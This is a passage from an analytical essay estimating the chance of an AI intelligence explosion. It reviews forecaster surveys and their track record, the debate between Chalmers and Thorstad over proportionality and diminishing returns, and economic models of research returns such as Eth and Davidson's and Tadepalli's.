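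The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely source of a sharp speed-up, and that a big acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. METR also asked for forecasts assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

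METR concluded that if AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects, most of the disagreement about acceleration would be settled. The medians support this, but nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts barely moved, which is a little odd because such AI ought to make faster research more likely. Perhaps they already expected it. With eight respondents, though, the median depends on the two people in the middle, and METR itself describes the results as only suggestive. The experts did respond to a stronger condition. They thought threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

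The two groups disagreed much more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy consumption within a year. Superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5% for all four, while experts' were above 18%. The gap persisted when both groups assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration. Their written explanations suggest that one reason may be that experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this.

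A 20% chance of threefold acceleration before 2029 is different from a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion. Progress could triple in speed and then slow down again, and the question counts acceleration from any cause, including a burst of spending. But the question covers only a few years, and an explosion could begin at any time this century.

LEAP's panelists have answered mostly indirect questions about the same mechanism. The institute designed the round of November and December 2025 around the idea that AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's forecasts of coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 2.6 times their 2024 capacity by 2030, in line with ordinary energy projections,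 and gave even odds that by the end of 2032 three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. Such forecasts could reflect an expectation of either an explosion or a steady AI boom.

A newer round better shows what panelists think would follow human-level AI. In June and July 2026, the institute asked about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, as described in an earlier round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in this scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, up from a recent 2%, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more. The median expert also expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 in this scenario, compared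 with 85 if progress is slow.

These are large changes by historical standards, but 5% is a sixth of the 30% that economists often use to define explosive growth. The median panelist apparently does not expect explosive growth, even two decades after machines match the best humans. Output could lag behind AI ability, so the growth forecast is only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion. But it would be surprising if someone who expected AI far above human ability forecast a life expectancy of 95 years seven decades later.

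In the April and May round, LEAP panelists also assigned probabilities to levels on a scale of technological importance, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. These figures may look bolder than the median growth forecasts because a minority of very high answers can raise an average well above the typical answer.

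A Metaculus question by casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks users to estimate the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence. In October 2025, the median from 332 forecasters was about 33 months, and the middle half ranged from roughly 9 months to 11 years. This put between a quarter and a half of the probability within two years of weak AGI. A few months earlier, the median was similar, with a 12% chance that the gap would exceed fifty years. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of vastly better machines within two years of HLMI, which is a much more advanced starting point than weak AGI.

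The Metaculus answers are not very consistent with each other. In October 2025, adding the median gap to the median date for weak AGI put superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before the site's median date for general AI. Some inconsistency is expected, because medians don't add exactly and the questions have different writers and definitions. But far fewer people answered the gap question, and they probably expected faster progress than the larger crowd. The gap question also closes in 2150 and resolves in 2200, so nobody answering it is likely to lose points for being wrong.

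### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. Four of them concerned AI performance, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
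| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected carbon capture from the air to grow far more than it did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

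LEAP's forecasts have had similar trouble. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed, though the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

The April and May 2026 round produced a clearer example. Panelists forecast METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the round opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

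Group forecasts have not always underestimated AI progress. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, compares median forecasts for several benchmarks with the results. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. Their forecasts were too low by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and by about 13 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier check using 259 questions, found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users had expected more progress than occurred.

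Individual enthusiasts have often predicted advances far too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five predictions it has settled, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one hit was a prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025. The site picks the loudest public predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't fairly estimate how often optimists are right. The panels' biggest misses were on test scores, while the enthusiasts' misses were mostly about AI replacing workers or surpassing people outright. AI's test scores can therefore rise faster than most forecasters expect even when its effects on the world arrive later than enthusiasts expect.

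### Whether a good record on short questions carries over

There is a reasonable case for trusting people who forecast well. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, so their skill does not disappear as soon as the forecasting period lengthens. Combining forecasts also helped in the 2022 tournament, where the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

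But the tournament gives little reason to extrapolate from 300 days to 75 years. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "the current trend will continue". Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also score well every year until an intelligence explosion began.

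The dispute over AI in particular is about how to interpret the run of misses. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no real anomaly. Good forecasters should be wrong on about one in twenty of the things they call 95% certain, and AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so several misses might amount to a single mistake. By the superforecasters' probabilities in the table, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 if they were independent, which would be damning. It could be as high as 2.3%, which is fairly ordinary bad luck, if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible.

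Others thought that superforecasters' usual method fails on AI. They typically start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust a little. In most fields this beats reasoning from a grand theory, but people who relied on one big idea, that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power and data, may have done better here. The misses have also continued since 2022, which makes one-off bad luck a less convincing explanation. It seems sensible to raise superforecasters' estimates of near-term AI progress, including their 8% for threefold acceleration, but four related benchmarks are not enough evidence to determine by how much.

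The correction applies mainly to forecasts of how soon capable AI will arrive. None of the resolved questions tested whether AI research speeds up once AI does most of it. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about this speedup, because steady progress from more computing power would produce the same scores as the early stage of a self-reinforcing loop.

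AI forecasters don't yet solve this problem. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Yet AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Both weaknesses apply to estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion given human-level AI, because that is a conditional question about AI progress.

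Some better tests will come at the start of 2029, when the period covered by METR's question on threefold acceleration ends, and in 2030, when more of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve, including the one on which superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance. Threefold acceleration would be the more informative result because it concerns the speed of progress rather than the arrival of a capable machine.

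## Philosophical arguments that an explosion is likely or unlikely

Philosophers who write about the intelligence explosion set out their reasons at length but rarely give a number, whereas survey respondents and panelists mostly give numbers without reasons.

The best-known philosophical case for an explosion is by David Chalmers, who rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

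1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept all three premises and still doubt that an explosion will happen by 2100. He gave a probability only for the first premise, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040. That estimate covers the first part of the two-part formula but not the explosion itself.

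He supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He later gave this second argument less weight, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect. Any beings who ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, even if that almost never happens. Most of the disagreement is no longer about the first premise, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100.

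The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible in this sense, and neither is brain emulation, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, is probably extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The second premise therefore seems fairly safe. Someone who rejects it would have to hold that human intelligence is close to a maximum, or that people can build systems as intelligent as themselves but not more intelligent.

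### Proportionality

The third premise is that AI slightly above human level will lead to AI far above it. Chalmers argues that the first AI+ will be more intelligent than its creators by some ratio, so it can design a system that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. Repeating this for enough generations produces superintelligence. The argument works only if an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

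Suppose the first generation is 10% more intelligent than its makers, and superintelligence means 100 times the starting level, a threshold Chalmers offers as an example.

| Each generation's percentage gain | Level the process approaches | Generations needed to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | No limit | 49 |
| 1% smaller than the last | About 17,000 times the start | 65 |
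| 10% smaller than the last | About 2.7 times the start | Never gets there |
| Half the last | About 1.2 times the start | Never gets there |

Strict proportionality fails in the last three rows, but in one of them the process still goes far past superintelligence. Showing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to refute the argument, because the outcome depends on how fast they diminish.

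The table leaves out time. If the process starts in 2050 and each generation takes a year, steady gains reach the threshold in 2099, while gains that shrink by 1% a generation reach it in 2115. If each generation takes three months, both reach it by 2067. Ord calls the time each generation takes the generation time and considers it a neglected part of the problem.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, but that this made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that high returns will last through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers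 conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right, so the proportionality thesis remains a conjecture.

Chalmers more or less accepted this in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on the article. He wrote that the prospects for a full explosion "may turn largely on" such questions, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on them. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the pupils' brains set a limit. A defender of the original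 argument has to explain why designing AI is different. The best answer is probably that an AI designer can change the machine's "brain", whereas a teacher cannot redesign the pupils' brains.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on proportionality. Even if AI stopped getting more intelligent soon after passing human level, it could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a system that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did over five years in the Manhattan Project, and suggests that it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

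In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI this century and, if it arrives, a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. Their argument relied heavily on the advantages software has over brains. Software can run on more hardware than fits in a skull, and its owners can copy it in minutes and edit it directly. If an AI could do AI research as well as a human, its owners could therefore quickly make a very large number of copies, without having to invent a more intelligent one.

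This makes a large speed-up in research more plausible. It is weaker evidence that AI will far exceed human ability, because a million competent researchers may not be able to design something much better than themselves. The words "substantial" and "good" are also consistent with a combined probability anywhere from 18% (30% × 60%) to 64% (80% × 80%).

### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and questions only whether rapid growth would continue from there. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is narrower than the claim that an explosion will happen by 2100. He points out, for instance, that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he considers such exponential growth often too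 slow to count as an explosion. But twenty years of growth could begin as late as 2079 and still finish this century.

Thorstad's main empirical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

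Thorstad uses the same figures against Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further gain requires. To get explosive growth, Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that progress was getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better hardware had not been constant.

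That is a good objection to Bostrom's version, but an explosion only requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of progress, and in a feedback loop each improvement in AI adds to that effort. Under Moore's law, for example, a doubling every two years gives about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Better chips in the 1980s did not produce more chip engineers. If each doubling had also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would have grown by far more than the eighteenfold that was needed.

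Chip design may be a poor guide to AI software, for which economists have made separate, uncertain estimates of the returns to research. But the example shows that an explosion could still happen even as new ideas get harder to find. The faster the difficulty rises, the less likely an explosion becomes.

People who argue that an explosion is likely also cite evolution as evidence about returns. *New report*, the announcement of Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposes that the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence of increasing returns. Brains would have kept getting bigger only if the extra tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring was improving. This gives some reason to doubt that returns collapse just above human level. But the evidence is weak because natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, which are very different from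 the ability to design a better brain.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if most of AI research can be sped up enormously, the slowest part may limit the overall pace. If nine-tenths of a process took no time and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, particularly mining materials, building factories and generating power, and he thinks one such step could be enough to slow the loop.

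The main published reply is that the loop may not need those steps. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a software intelligence explosion is plausible once AI can fully automate AI research. This answers the claim that factories must delay everything, but it doesn't address bottlenecks inside software research, where someone still has to run experiments and wait for the results. If software alone proves too weak, the slower hardware loops that Forethought describes could still drive an explosion.

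*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) examines how waiting for test results slows progress. Luuk simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses, with more intelligent agents better at choosing which one to test next. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish in a simulated physical field, and 9.4 units in a digital one where each test took a hundredth as long. The benefit of intelligence was also limited, as an agent nine times as good at choosing could be at most nine times as fast.

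The ceiling arises partly because agents in Luuk's simulation cannot invent quicker tests as they become more intelligent. Real researchers routinely do, for instance by trying an idea on a small model before a large one. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in AI research, which is mostly digital. It probably doesn't disappear, because training a large model can take months.

For a forecast to 2100, a bottleneck of this kind mostly means slower progress. Research at ten times today's pace would fit 500 years of ordinary progress into 50. That might well be enough to produce superintelligence, but a constant tenfold speed-up isn't strictly an intelligence explosion, because progress doesn't keep accelerating. Bottlenecks therefore reduce the probability of an explosion more than that of superintelligence.

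But ingenuity can't remove physical limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He argues that any route to better AI will eventually run into comparable limits.

Chalmers agrees that physics imposes limits but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near them. Evolution had to build brains from living cells and fit them through a birth canal, so it would be an odd coincidence if they were close to the best possible. Since an explosion doesn't have to continue forever, physical limits matter for superintelligence only if they lie close to human level. Thorstad's objection about physical limits should lower the estimate less than his other objections.

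### Computing power, intelligence and environment

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If this pattern continues, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

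How convincing this is depends on the scale of measurement. Chess ratings are designed so that each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, and that only scales close to our ordinary idea of intelligence are of interest. But nobody has a scale that shows whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

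Recent modellers avoid this problem by measuring efficiency instead. If software needs half as much computing power to do the same research, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord warns that such models describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, and that nobody has properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's objection also applies to these models, in a weaker form. Efficiency could rise quickly while ability rose slowly, producing an enormous number of capable AI researchers but no superintelligence.

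In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to treating intelligence as a quantity inside a machine. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture, and that a brain with greater potential achieves little in surroundings that don't require it. On his account, most human problem-solving ability is stored in civilization, as language, books and tools, so no single mind could redesign itself to superintelligence. He also cited science as an example of an existing self-improving system, since it produces the instruments and trained people needed for more science. He thought its progress was roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources, because each field gets harder and coordination takes more effort.

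Chalmers had answered a similar objection five years earlier. If a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, designers can give AI both by putting it in a robot or a rich simulation with other intelligent systems. Language models also learn from much of what civilization has written down, so they don't start from nothing. And a human mind needs more than the right surroundings, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn algebra.

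Chollet's point about environments is a much stronger objection to a lone machine improving itself in isolation than to a company with thousands of AI researchers, data centres and access to the scientific literature. His point about linear progress is more serious, and resembles Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find. Both have the same gap. Scientific discoveries have never directly multiplied the number of scientists, so the history of science can't show what would happen if they did. Depending on how fast returns fall, the loop could peter out, as Chollet argues, or just run more slowly than enthusiasts expect.

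### Does an extraordinary claim need a low prior?

Thorstad's most general objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, the probability someone should give it before looking at the specific evidence. A lower prior does require stronger evidence. Evidence that is ten times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false should raise a 1% prior to about 9% and a 20% prior to about 71%. It is difficult to decide how low the prior for an intelligence explosion should be.

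There are decent reasons to start with a low probability of an explosion. Very fast growth rarely lasts. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which continued growth would have made the human population infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Predictions of a singularity also have a poor record. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Yudkowsky later withdrew his 1996 prediction that the singularity would come by 2021.

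The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that being able to visualize a future is not evidence that it is likely, and gave domed cities and commuting by jet-pack as examples. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with replies, answers that some science fiction does come true and that there are good reasons to expect a singularity. That reply is fair, but the case then depends on those reasons, and Pinker is right that a vivid scenario does not strengthen them.

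But how extraordinary the claim is depends on the version. In the model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about eighteen months, and a very low prior for that seems reasonable. The claim that AI will improve itself to far above human level over several decades is much less specific and deserves a higher prior. Combining a low prior with specific obstacles can also count the same evidence twice. Fast growth rarely lasts, because ideas run out, bottlenecks appear and resources are finite. A low prior based on past growth already partly accounts for these obstacles, so anyone who starts from one shouldn't lower the estimate by the full amount again for each obstacle.

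Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who believe in an explosion. That is a sensible rule for a debate, but it doesn't determine how likely an explosion is. If Chalmers's argument for proportionality fails, readers should return to the probability they assigned before reading it, which might be 2% or 30%. An estimate of 2% needs reasons as much as one of 60% does. Chalmers divides the burden more evenly, asking opponents to say which obstacle will stop an explosion and defenders to show that none will.

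He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation: people, or the AI systems themselves, may decide not to build the next generation. When he raised this at the American military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent such AI, because another country might then build it first. The conversation was informal, but it suggests that the probability of an explosion depends partly on decisions that no theory of intelligence can predict.

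### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the record so far should make us more sceptical about near-term catastrophe. He writes that in the sixty years since Good's essay there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He adds that attempts at self-improving AI have levelled off after one or two cycles, that people rather than models came up with every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025, and that progress has followed smooth curves without sudden acceleration.

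Sixty years without an explosion is weak evidence against Good's theory, because the theory is about what happens *after* a machine surpasses people at designing machines. For nearly all of that time, no machine came close. People who think an explosion inevitable and people who think it impossible would both have expected none between 1965 and 2020. In the terms used above, the likelihood ratio for those years is close to 1, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate of what follows human-level AI.

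Two of El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they appear. He calculated his curve of smooth progress from the growth in computing power, not from measured results. His formula assumes a smooth relationship, so the curve could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if one had occurred. He also reports that annual gains on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

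El Louadi's claim that nobody has observed recursive self-improvement was too strong when he made it, if the term covers any AI that helps to improve AI. Ord gives examples from before 2025, including AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. His more recent examples include AI that writes code for new AI systems and AI that runs experiments to improve them step by step. Ord describes his examples as minor. None of them is sustained, autonomous self-improvement, so they don't refute El Louadi's narrower claim that nobody has observed that. Measurements inside AI companies are a better test of how long the narrower claim will hold.

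Chalmers and Thorstad could agree on every row of the table of generations above and still disagree about which row describes AI research. Philosophical argument has shown that this depends on how fast the gains shrink, how long each generation takes, how much of the work resists acceleration and how far the ceiling is above human level, but it can't determine any of these values. It makes extreme estimates hard to defend, because anyone who puts the conditional chance below 1% has to be nearly certain that returns fall quickly, and anyone who puts it above 95% has to be nearly certain that they don't and that nobody will intervene. To narrow the range, researchers have to measure how much additional research each further improvement in AI requires.

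## Models of AI research that yield a probability

Several economists and forecasters have tried to calculate how quickly the gains from AI research would shrink. They model how research effort improves technology, assume that AI supplies the effort, and use past data to estimate whether progress would then speed up or slow down. Nearly all of this work concerns a software intelligence explosion, with hardware and human staff held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds such an explosion in 49% of simulated cases, which is not the same as a 49% probability that one will happen.

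### The basic model

The usual starting point is a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, its central equation is:

**growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β**

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 because teams working at the same time often duplicate each other's results. The exponent β is positive and represents how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. If research effort stayed constant, the growth rate of A would keep falling as A rose.

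If AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, which rises over time if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, r, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

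Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two such systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up whenever a doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the workforce has doubled. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

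### Estimating r from past progress

Although people have done nearly all AI research so far, researchers can still estimate r from that record by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, for instance, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth in research effort of about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They put little trust in this figure because they inferred research effort from the number of American programmers and computer science degrees.

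They consider image recognition a better guide. Epoch AI's analysis of that field gave a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, the only one below 1, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted r upward for two reasons. Most of the data cover only the efficiency of training, but developers also improve models after training, for example by giving them tools, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, since the data cover only how efficiently AI can do things it could already do. These adjustments gave a best guess of about 1 to 4, which Eth and Davidson lowered to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware was growing throughout the period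 that the data cover, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth.

On a ratio scale, 1 is midway between 0.5 and 2, so someone who thought r equally likely to fall in either half of that range would put the chance of acceleration at 50%. Eth and Davidson concluded that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI can fully automate AI research, hardware stays fixed and people don't hold it back, though they added that nobody can be confident either way. Their conclusion rests mostly on judgment, because the adjustments behind it do, and those adjustments are as large as the differences between fields.

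### How fast and how far

Progress can be very fast for a while even when r is below the threshold of 1. The table assumes that r and the amount of hardware stay constant, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month once AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson use this starting point in their examples. They think efficiency currently doubles about every six months, but that a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers could cut this to a month or two.

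| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency gain in the first year | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long | 10-fold | 300 years | 7 billion years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 46-fold | 4.5 years | 1,800 years |
| 1 | The same | 4,100-fold | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times as long | 110,000-fold | 8 months | 17 months |
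| 3 | 0.63 times as long | Reaches infinity in under 3 months | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

With an r of 1, progress does not accelerate, yet efficiency rises a thousandfold only about two months later than with an r of 1.07. The gap then widens quickly, and by the end of the first year efficiency is about 27 times higher at 1.07 than at 1. Even at 0.7, where progress slows from the start, efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than five years. The time needed for a billionfold gain differs enormously between the three values. A forecast to 2100 therefore depends heavily on how much software can improve, and how much of that improvement AI would need before it far exceeded human ability.

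No software can keep improving forever on the same hardware, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to lie just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Developers will probably train that AI with far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests much more efficient learning is possible.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion. In their model, AI's share of research labour grows gradually as AI becomes more efficient. Their central value for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. To estimate the limits of software, they interviewed people about how it might become more efficient than the brain, and by how much.

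In an online discussion of the paper, one author called the estimates of these limits especially speculative. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. It would presumably also make it more likely that software reaches its limits early. Davidson and Houlden's results are therefore better evidence about how soon progress would speed up than about how far it would go.

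### Capability and efficiency

A model with a single r treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that depend on one another and lets AI improve in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones.

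If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit research output. The model includes a setting for how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. At the central value of that setting, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. The maximum is about 370-fold if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and about 130,000-fold at 99%. If no such substitution were possible, the maximum at 90% would be only tenfold.

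If AI improves only in capability, the fixed stock of computers limits progress. AI can take on more kinds of work, but it has to spread the same computing power across all of them, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Capability and efficiency therefore each have their own returns to research, and a software explosion requires both to exceed 1. In the long run, the lower of the two, r, determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by about 2^(r−1). If r is 1.07, growth becomes 5% faster with each doubling (2^0.07 = 1.05), and the growth rate doubles only after cumulative research has increased about 20,000-fold. If r is 0.45, growth becomes 32% slower with each doubling (2^−0.55 = 0.68), and the growth rate halves after an increase of about 3.5-fold.

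### Estimating the two returns

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli uses the times skilled people needed for METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. Combining this with growth in research staff gives capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60–8.22).

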